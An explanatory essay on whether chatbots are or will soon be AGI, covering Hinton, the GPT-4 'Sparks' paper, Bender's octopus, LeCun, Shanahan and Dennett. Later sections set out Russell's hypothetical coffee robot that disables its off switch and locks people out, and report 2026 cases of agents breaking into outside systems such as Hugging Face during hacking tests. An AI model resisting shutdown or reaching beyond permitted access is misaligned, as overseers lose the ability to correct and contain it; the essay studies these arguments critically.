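Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. According to MIT Sloan, he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In May 2023, just after resigning from Google, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether such systems would become more intelligent than people, and he thought they were now very close, Fortune (2023) reported. He was a little more guarded with the BBC, saying that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, but that he thought they soon might be, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

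One of his main reasons was that copies of a digital network can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies are each trained on a different part of a library, the training program can work out how each part should change the network's adjustable values, combine those changes and apply the result to every copy. Each copy then learns from the text used to train all the others. This works because the copies have the same adjustable values in the same places.

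People can't share knowledge this way. A person stores what she learns in the connections between her brain cells, and those connections are different in everyone else's brain. She has to put her knowledge into words, and her listener has to learn it from them, usually slowly and with gaps. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton said the digital copies were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned. He thought this was how chatbots could know so much more than any one person.

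This argument doesn't depend on a machine sounding human, and would apply just as well to a network that only forecast the weather. It describes training better than everyday use, because a chatbot doesn't normally change its weights during a conversation, so what one user teaches it doesn't reach the other copies. Sharing what each copy learns explains how a system could come to *know* more than any person, which is easier to accept than the claim that it will reason better than any person. Hinton didn't need a definition of AGI, because he was comparing biological and digital learning and had come to think that the digital kind might be better.

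### GPT-4 and the unicorn

Bubeck's team had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. In March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of 155 pages that presented the model as a step towards AGI. Deccan Herald, which carried a *New York Times* report on the paper, describes some of what they asked GPT-4 to do:

- explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail (it put the eggs on the book in three rows and laid the laptop on top);
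- prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers;
- write a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for US president;
- write a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from age, weight, blood tests and other data.

GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn impressed Bubeck most. He had asked for it in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams with code, and was fairly sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. The picture was crude, but it had a head, legs, a tail and a horn. When the team later deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, it restored the horn. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because the model had to work out which part was missing from a particular piece of code.

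The team set aside standard benchmarks for two reasons. First, they didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on, so its training data might have included the questions. Google had put a secret code in one set of test questions to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Second, tests designed for people assume that the test-taker has ordinary human abilities. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, but interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not have retained it.

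Bubeck preferred to ask for things no one could find online and then question the answers. He told Microsoft Research that interaction was "of the essence of intelligence". His method is close to Turing's oral examination, except that the examiners chose the questions as they went and also decided what to report.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that the Microsoft team admitted in the paper's introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because the team had used an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one. Microsoft, a backer of OpenAI, also had a stake in the result. Sébastien Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee said they had chosen the word "sparks"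 partly to catch other researchers' imagination.

These objections are fair. A collection of striking successes shows that a system *can* do something, which was news in March 2023, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. Bubeck did describe failures, such as when he gave GPT-4 an equation and asked which digit to change to get a different total. It guessed instead of trying the possibilities, then produced a justification for its guess. His claim was also more modest than the paper's reputation suggests. He accepted the label "lower-case" AGI, meaning a system that can discuss and reason about any topic and use tools, but not the upper-case label, partly because GPT-4 had no memory from one session to the next.

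### Two claims that AGI has arrived

Seven months later, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped the qualification. They argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already general, despite their flaws, and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it could run any kind of program, and later computers improved on it in every other respect.

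The kind of generality that matters most to the argument is what they call "instructability", meaning that a user can describe a new task in a sentence and the model will attempt it. They give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters. ("Give" and "take" would do.) Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could never have attempted a new task like this, however well someone explained it. People use language to reach all of an instructable system's other abilities, which is a much better reason to care about conversation than how natural it sounds.

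Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against confusing fluency with intelligence, a mistake they call the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone to take seriously. They also admit that chatbots made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not qualified to practise law or medicine just because they could pass the exams. Their claim therefore depends on defining AGI by breadth, with a rather low bar for quality, and Morris and colleagues rejected that low bar. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

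By February 2026, when *Nature* published the comment by Chen and colleagues, defenders of the claim could point to depth of ability as well as breadth. The four academics start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they require both. As Johnson explains, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, and the next requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. They think the best LLMs have reached both tiers. They don't require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because hardly any human reaches it.

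This view relies on much the same principle as Turing's, that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't demand this of machines. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher at New York University, answered on Daily Nous with an old counterexample, a look-up table big enough to store a reply for every possible conversation. He argued that such a table would behave perfectly but have no intelligence.

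Such a table couldn't exist. With only 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible texts of 1,000 characters, but only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants this but says the point is conceptual, and he's right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But the example is weak evidence about real machines, because a system that answers far more questions than it could store must work out some of its answers. Maudlin adds that LLMs show an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

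His better argument concerns background knowledge. In a grocery shop, he says, a glance is enough to tell you that something is fruit, unless you know that people have been busy making fakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses the idea:

odds of intelligence after hearing the answers = odds before × P(answers | intelligent) ÷ P(answers | not intelligent)

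In 1950 the probability that an unintelligent system could converse fluently was close to zero, because nothing unintelligent could discuss Mr Pickwick. That probability is higher for a system trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, so small talk should change our minds much less. A correct solution to a problem unlike anything in the training text should still count for a lot, so the expert tier matters more to the case than the conversational one. Such a solution is also the best reply to the charge that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text.

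Other critics attack the definition. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, points out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias to require control of a body. They reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They also exclude autonomy and quick learning from their definition. Each exclusion is defensible, but together they leave out much of what current systems do worst. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes a related complaint that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though its larger objection is to the question itself.

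### The AI effect

Defenders of these claims often accuse their critics of redefining intelligence every time a machine succeeds, a pattern called the AI effect. The best-known summary, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Many people considered chess a mark of intelligence before computers played it well, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the result to brute-force calculation.

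Turing anticipated resistance to the idea that machines could be intelligent. He collected predictions that no machine would ever do certain things, such as fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream, and thought people mostly based them on the limited machines they had seen. He also noticed that describing how a machine could do one of these things rarely impressed anyone, because listeners found any mechanical method "really rather base". Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, gives a similar explanation of the resistance today, comparing it to the discomfort that Copernicus and Darwin caused.

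That may explain why some people resist, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People had reason to think that a machine able to beat Kasparov would be good at many other things. Deep Blue showed that it needn't be, so they were right to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that if passing a test isn't enough, the test should change. "It's only calculation" was also more informative about Deep Blue than "it's only prediction" is about an LLM, because engineers knew how Deep Blue chose its moves, whereas Leon Bergen, another of the four, concedes of today's systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

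Critics, in turn, accuse enthusiasts of lowering the standard for general intelligence until existing products could meet it. In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode about the Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the hosts call the essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

Either side could answer the charge by naming its test in advance. Bubeck did this in 2023 when he said that proving theorems no human knew how to prove would be a clear demonstration, and that GPT-4 couldn't do it. This is a good test of whether a system can produce new knowledge, but it is harder to defend as a test of general intelligence because nearly all people would fail it.

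## The view that fluent language misleads about intelligence

Sceptics about chatbots make several arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about meaning, another is about the human brain, and another, Yann LeCun's, is about the best way to build an intelligent machine. Only LeCun's argument implies that AGI is still some way off. The others could all be sound even if a company built AGI next year, because they concern how much we can infer about a chatbot from its fluency.

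### The octopus

Bender's best-known argument starts from a definition. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the intent may be to get someone to close the window. Understanding the remark means working out i from e. But the window and the cold are outside language, and a text-only training set contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text can't learn M, however much text it gets.

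"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A's messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

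At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk, which only has to be coherent. Next she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that these words turn up in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A accepts the reply because she assumes that B has thought about her instructions. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to help her make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because that requires connecting the words to real sticks and real bears, so it would fail the Turing test at this point.

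A supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random) comes from a 2021 paper in which Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made much the same point about meaning. Freire and colleagues think the phrase draws attention to a kind of training that gives a model no contact with the situations in which people speak, and that people misread it as denying that LLMs have any abilities or internal structure. This reading is a little generous, because Bender and her co-authors wrote that a model stitches its text together "haphazardly", which is hard to reconcile with what GPT-4 could do.

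### What the octopus could have learned

Bender and Koller's octopus argument applies only to systems that learn from the form of language alone, so it exempts a system trained on, for example, text paired with photographs. They also imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. They thought it would fail, since code alone doesn't show what a program does. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could learn some of Java's meaning from them.

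Today's leading chatbots mostly fall under this exemption. Developers train them on images as well as text, on people's ratings, and on tasks such as programming, where other software runs the model's code and reports whether it works. The octopus had no such feedback, so the argument is much stronger against GPT-2 than against GPT-5.

A language model may also learn more from prediction alone than the story suggests. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network was trained only on lists of moves, with no picture or description of a board. The researchers could nevertheless read the position of the discs from the network's internal values. When they altered those values to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark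 found that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents places and dates internally in an orderly way.

Freire and colleagues caution that researchers may be able to decode information from a network that the network doesn't use. This worry is reasonable in general, but the Othello experiment largely answers it, because changing the network's internal board changed its moves. Even so, the network may have the structure of the board without any link to a real one, just as a map of a city can be accurate even if its owner has no idea which city it shows. Bender and Koller could accept the experiment's results and still say that this link is missing.

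Whether the missing link matters depends partly on how we define meaning. Piantadosi and Hill apply a theory in which a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it supports, so part of what "dog" means is that a dog is an animal. Text contains many such inferences. Freire and colleagues doubt that LLMs process concepts as this theory requires, but the theory shows that the octopus argument can't settle the matter by definition alone.

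Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, contrary to Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would be useless in an emergency. They argued that more text would not be enough because the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network can learn a procedure instead, as with addition. A defender can still say that the advice is useful only because A understands it. That may be true, but then the argument is no longer about what the system can do, which is what most definitions of AGI are about.

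Bender and Koller didn't claim that machines would never understand language, and they allowed that large language models might become important parts of a system that understands it.

### Good at language, good at thought

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal competence, which is getting the language itself right, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Their argument doesn't need a theory of meaning.

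A person with formal competence writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. She knows that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence draws on much more than language, including reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. Mahowald and colleagues call inferring functional competence from formal competence the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. It is an easy mistake to make because the people we talk to usually have both.

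Some of the evidence for this view comes from brain scans. A network of areas, usually in the left half of the brain, becomes active when people listen to, read or produce sentences. The same areas don't respond when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

The rest of the evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand speech, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and manage complicated social situations. They should have lost these abilities too if thinking depended on the same resources as language.

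This is strong evidence that people can think without language. However, a sceptic about chatbots needs evidence of the reverse, that something can produce fluent language with little thought, and aphasia doesn't provide it. The scans help more, since they suggest that the brain systems that process sentences aren't the ones that reason. But everyone scanned had both systems, so the scans don't show that fluent language can occur without reasoning.

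Language models could write grammatically before they could write sensibly. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A very simple one, based on three-word sequences in *Moby Dick*, wrote that it "is gulped and gone". GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense as a whole, including the remark that "people are just machines". GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave answers that a person might have written. With GPT-2, at least, anyone who judged the model's thinking by its grammar would have been badly wrong.

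Some object to drawing conclusions about LLMs from the brain. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023), which is itself sceptical about LLMs, points out that separate mechanisms in the brain don't show that language and thought *develop* separately. Language may shape how a child learns to think. If it does, we can't assume that a system that learns language will learn nothing else.

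Mahowald and colleagues largely accept this last point. People put a lot of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can learn some of it from text. They judged the LLMs of 2023 and early 2024 to be close to human level in formal English but patchy in functional competence, and noted that developers had begun to rely on human feedback and additional software to improve the latter. Later models do much better on many reasoning tasks. This is consistent with the distinction, which allows one system to have both competences. The distinction does mean that good grammar is hardly evidence either way about whether a chatbot can reason, so someone who wants to know should test its reasoning.

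### LeCun's objection

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. He agrees that fluent language misleads people, and says in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". He also makes the stronger claim that training on text will never produce human-level intelligence.

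He made an early version of this case with the philosopher Jacob Browning after Lemoine declared LaMDA a person. Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, argued that no system trained on words and sentences alone would reach a human level of understanding. LeCun now supports the claim with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and roughly two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve. Taking the higher figure for text:

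text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest language models get from text, though a person would need thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that training only on text can't produce human-level AI.

The calculation doesn't prove this. The two totals are roughly equal, so they can't show that LLMs have too little data. The kind of data is what matters, and counting bytes doesn't measure that. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas writers choose what is worth putting into words. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though they can still touch things and move around. LeCun's better point is that people rarely write down what everyone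 learns by handling objects, such as what happens when you tilt a full cup.

LeCun wants to build a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. To plan, it would predict the result of each action available to it and choose the action whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. If a robot's camera shows a glass sliding off a table, a system that predicts every pixel of the next image has to guess where each splinter will land. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a simplified internal description, something like "broken glass on the floor". He thinks that predicting every detail works for language because language consists of separate units, but fails for the continuous, noisy data from cameras and other sensors.

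LeCun's statements in 2026 vary in strength. In a February speech in India, he called LLMs a dead end on the road to AGI and said no robot can yet do what a cat can, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In June he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He added that his own approach wouldn't produce results next year either. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that by September he was telling students in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His company has raised just over a billion dollars on the premise that the rest of the industry is taking the wrong approach, so he has as much at stake commercially as the people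 he criticises.

One good reply is that hardly any leading developer still trains only on text. If images, video and practical feedback supply what text leaves out, LeCun's premise can be true but not apply to the systems companies are building. He can answer that adding pictures to a system designed to predict words isn't enough, but that is a claim about design, which his calculation about the optic nerve doesn't support.

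LeCun also said in February that agents must be able to predict the consequences of their actions, and that LLMs can't do this. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed their isolated test environment badly. He may be right about the design, but it is hard to see how agents could break into another company's systems without some ability to predict the consequences of their actions.

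His objection makes most sense as a claim about the physical world. He concedes that LLMs are strong in programming, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. A system that could do most office work but couldn't load a dishwasher would fall short of what he calls human-level intelligence. It might still meet someone else's definition of AGI and put many people out of work.

LeCun dislikes the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and any good chess program beats him. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable,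 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right about that, but it has little bearing on how soon AGI might arrive or whether anyone should fear it. A machine that matched people in all of our specialities would matter just as much whether or not we called it general. The paper says that AI doesn't have to be general to be groundbreaking.

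### Chatbots as a cultural technology

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, argued that LLMs are best understood as cultural and social technologies, and that the debate is wrong to treat them as intelligent agents. In their view, LLMs let people use information that other people have gathered, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do.

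Prices are a good example. If drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price of flour goes up, and a baker in another country uses less of it. She doesn't need to know about the drought, because the price sums up what thousands of farmers and traders know, leaving out nearly all the detail. On this view, an LLM similarly condenses what a vast number of people have written into a form that someone can consult by asking a question. Farrell and his colleagues think it is unhelpful to ask whether a chatbot is cleverer than a person, much as it would be to ask whether the flour market is cleverer than the baker.

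The comparison explains how a chatbot can give a good answer about tax law without assuming that it has a mind like a lawyer's. It also suggests useful questions, such as who benefits from the summary and what it leaves out. The comparison doesn't imply that LLMs are harmless or unimportant, since print and markets changed societies enormously.

The library comparison fits AI agents less well, because a library doesn't write a program, run it, find the mistake and try again. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, although people set those goals and the limits on them. This seems a better description of the agents on Moltbook than either "library" or "mind". Those two categories also don't exclude each other, since a schoolteacher can pass on what other people have discovered and still be intelligent.

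Farrell and his colleagues reject the idea that today's models are early versions of a superintelligent agent. But calling a system a cultural technology doesn't show what its successors will be able to do, so the label is a weak argument about when AGI will arrive.

### "Knows" and "believes"

In a 2022 paper on how to talk about LLMs, Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, recommended caution with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks". People can follow this advice without first deciding what an LLM is. Shanahan suggested that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in a huge body of human writing. If it answers "Neil Armstrong", we can say that it has supplied those words, rather than that it knows the answer.

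Shanahan didn't want to ban words like "thinks" and "believes" from talk about chatbots. People say that a watch "thinks" it is still summer time, and nobody takes this literally. The same shorthand is riskier with a chatbot because the listener may take it literally. Shanahan also distinguished the bare model, which only predicts the next word, from the larger system around it. The bare model can't check a claim against the world and revise it, as someone who holds a belief normally can. Words like "believes" become more appropriate as developers connect the model to cameras, search engines and other sources of evidence.

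Descriptions of chatbots can contain assumptions that nobody has defended. A 2023 article in The Conversation cites a study that found ChatGPT's answers to patients more "empathetic" than doctors' answers. The study compared written answers, but "empathetic" suggests that ChatGPT cared about the patients. Freire and colleagues observe that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program sound like a speaker who means something.

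Later, Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot's conversation as role-play. When Sydney wrote that it loved Kevin Roose, we can say that the system was producing the lines of a character in love. This lets us describe the behaviour accurately without claiming that anything felt love.

The best reply to Shanahan's advice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we were justified in talking about something's beliefs and desires whenever doing so helped us predict its behavior. A person playing against a chess program does well to assume that it "wants" to protect its queen, and would gain nothing by studying its circuits. On this view, if the most reliable way to predict a chatbot's answers is to assume that it believes Armstrong walked on the Moon, we have no reason to avoid the word "believes". The Othello experiment gives this view some support, because the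 network contained something that worked rather like a belief about the board, and changing it changed the network's moves.

Dennett's reply justifies words like "knows" and "believes" only as far as they help us predict what a chatbot will do. A person who knows that Armstrong walked on the Moon will normally say so however we phrase the question. If a chatbot gives the right answer to one wording and a different name to another, saying "it knows" no longer helps us predict its answers reliably. Even the most careful description of what a chatbot "believes" doesn't tell us how much work it could do, so Shanahan's advice gives no reason to expect AGI earlier or later.

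## Two views that do not rest on whether chatbots are like us

Someone could agree with everything Bender and Shanahan say about chatbots and still fear AI for two reasons, neither of which requires the machine to have a mind. Bengio worries that a very capable system might do great damage in pursuit of a goal, even if nobody would mistake it for a person. Another worry is that a machine not much cleverer than today's chatbots might do damage because people mistake it for a person.

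### A fear older than chatbots

In 1965, a year before Weizenbaum described ELIZA, I. J. Good wrote about the danger of very capable machines. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes in the Second World War. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Yet his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon.

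In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why the machine might not be docile. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, even a trivial one, and that certain intermediate steps would help it achieve nearly any of them. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which ends up using the whole planet as raw material.

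Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, framed the argument in terms of ordinary engineering in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and build it to achieve that objective as well as it can. They rarely specify everything they care about, and a more capable machine will find more ways to achieve the objective while ruining something they left out.

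### Why a harmless goal could cause trouble

Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and a 95 per cent chance that it will deliver the coffee if nobody does. It could also disable its off switch first, which takes time and lowers the second figure to 94 per cent. With these invented numbers, its chances of delivering the coffee are:

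leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

disable the switch first: 1.00 × 0.94 = 0.94

A robot that simply picks the plan with the best chance of success will disable its off switch, even though it doesn't fear death or want power. It would probably do the same if its goal were to collect stamps or cure malaria, because it can't do either while it is off. Money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for most goals, so a capable system has a reason to acquire them.

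The designers could penalise the robot for touching its switch. If they subtract 0.5 from the second score, it falls to 0.44 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the robot may then lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. The designers can't list every such trick in advance if the robot is better than they are at finding them.

Russell proposes making the machine unsure what people want. For example, a robot might be considering a plan that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. The owner knows which value is correct and can stop the plan, in which case it is worth 0.

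go ahead regardless: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

let the owner decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by leaving her in control, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that the plan is good, and the robot may do better to ignore her if she often judges badly. The result is also about an idealised robot, and developers don't train LLMs to keep explicit probabilities about what their users value.

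The main objection is that people who fear such machines are projecting human motives onto them. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that we associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because evolution gave us both, but machines have no evolutionary history. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI says it is "simplistic anthropomorphism" to fear that runaway self-improvement or deception could emerge without being designed. He says developers would first have to build in memory, goal-setting, learning loops and something like motivation.

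The coffee robot is a good reply to LeCun and Zador, since it has no drive to dominate but still disables its off switch. Suleyman's version has a different problem. He points out that somebody has to build the capabilities on his list first, but that isn't very reassuring if companies are going to build them because customers want them. In the same essay, he says that these capabilities "seem inevitable" and that an agent is less useful the more its user has to specify every sub-goal.

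A stronger objection is that real systems don't work like the robot in the calculation. An LLM agent doesn't compare every possible plan and choose the one with the highest score. It has learned from human writing and ratings, and it may never consider sabotaging its off switch, or may treat this as something a good assistant doesn't do. Researchers who followed I. J. Good have shown that a goal can create an incentive to resist control, but we have to observe real systems to find out how strongly they respond to it.

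### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the agents in these cases were taking hacking tests at the time, in environments that their developers had meant to isolate.

People who fear capable systems consider this much better evidence than anything a chatbot says about itself. LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being switched off, but it did so in a conversation that invited such remarks. To break into a server, an agent has to find and use a real weakness, not just describe a break-in plausibly, and investigators can check the server's records afterwards. Access to another organisation's computers is also the kind of resource that Bostrom and Russell expected capable systems to acquire in pursuit of other goals.

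Critics blame the tests and the people who ran them. If a company tells an agent to break into computers and forgets to close off the network, the agent may be unable to tell where the exercise ends. LeCun made roughly this point when he said that OpenAI's agents had done what people asked. Saying that an AI "escaped" also makes it easy to forget that employees chose the task, set up the network and decided which safeguards to switch off.

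The critics are right about responsibility, but the robot in Russell's argument is obedient. It does exactly what its designers asked, and causes trouble because they asked for too little. An agent that attacks a real company because its test environment was badly designed is fairly close to what he had in mind. The critics' explanation does limit what we can infer, since the behavior of an agent told to hack is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if asked to book a flight. The explanation works less well for the reported cases that didn't come from hacking tests. A break-in also doesn't show that an agent would resist being switched off, which is a separate part of Russell's argument and needs its own evidence.

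### Counterfeit people

Dennett feared machines that pass for human. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) accused companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". He compared fake people to counterfeit money, which cheats whoever accepts it and makes everyone else suspicious of real notes.

The long extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* describe two dangers of counterfeit people. They might exploit our fears and talk us into policies that make us even easier to manipulate, or we might stop trusting anyone we meet online and give up on public life altogether. Dennett thought democracy would fail either way because it depends on citizens who can inform themselves and consent. He added that counterfeit people are weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. Nobody would have to intend the result, since companies will copy whichever fake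 people hold our attention best.

Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money. Many photocopiers won't copy banknotes because they recognise a pattern printed on them, and he hoped that phones and computers could detect a similar watermark in AI output and warn the user. He also wanted "horrific penalties" for removing the watermark, and he wanted companies to be liable when other people misuse their products.

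Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought Dennett had undermined his own position. His test for belief was usefulness, so they asked why a chatbot would be a counterfeit person if it is useful to treat it as a person. Another commenter answered that Dennett never said that everything with beliefs is a person. This seems right, because a chatbot could have beliefs in Dennett's sense and still deceive someone who thinks she is talking to a human.

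His watermark proposal is harder to defend. A photocopier only has to recognise a few banknote designs, whereas anyone can remove the hidden pattern from a chatbot's message by retyping it. Watermarks are more promising for images and sound.

Gary Marcus revived the proposal in 2026. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, he reports that people can now have agent software phone someone and pretend to be human. He also repeats a third-hand story about a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. He wants a US law against presenting machine output as human, and he would ban chatbots from using the first person. But criminals who are already committing fraud will ignore a ban on first-person chatbots, so it would mainly change the chatbots of honest companies. Dennett's idea of making companies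 liable is better suited to preventing fraud, because it gives the tools' suppliers a reason to stop it.

### AI that seems conscious

A chatbot can also mislead people who know that it is a machine. Suleyman expects companies or hobbyists to build "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without, in his view, being conscious. In August 2025 he thought this would take two or three years at most. It would need only existing models with added memory, tools and instructions in plain English.

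Memory is a large part of what makes a chatbot seem to have lasting preferences. Suppose a user asks her chatbot if it enjoyed yesterday's talk about her garden, and it says yes because that is the likely reply. The system may store this answer and bring it up a month later, as if the preference had lasted. After hundreds of such exchanges, it can give a consistent account of what it likes, and then it can say that it suffers when it doesn't get those things.

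Suleyman fears that many people will believe this and campaign for AI rights, which would divide societies and distract them from the welfare of people and animals. He wants companies to build AI that always presents itself as AI and never claims to feel shame or jealousy or to want a life of its own. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

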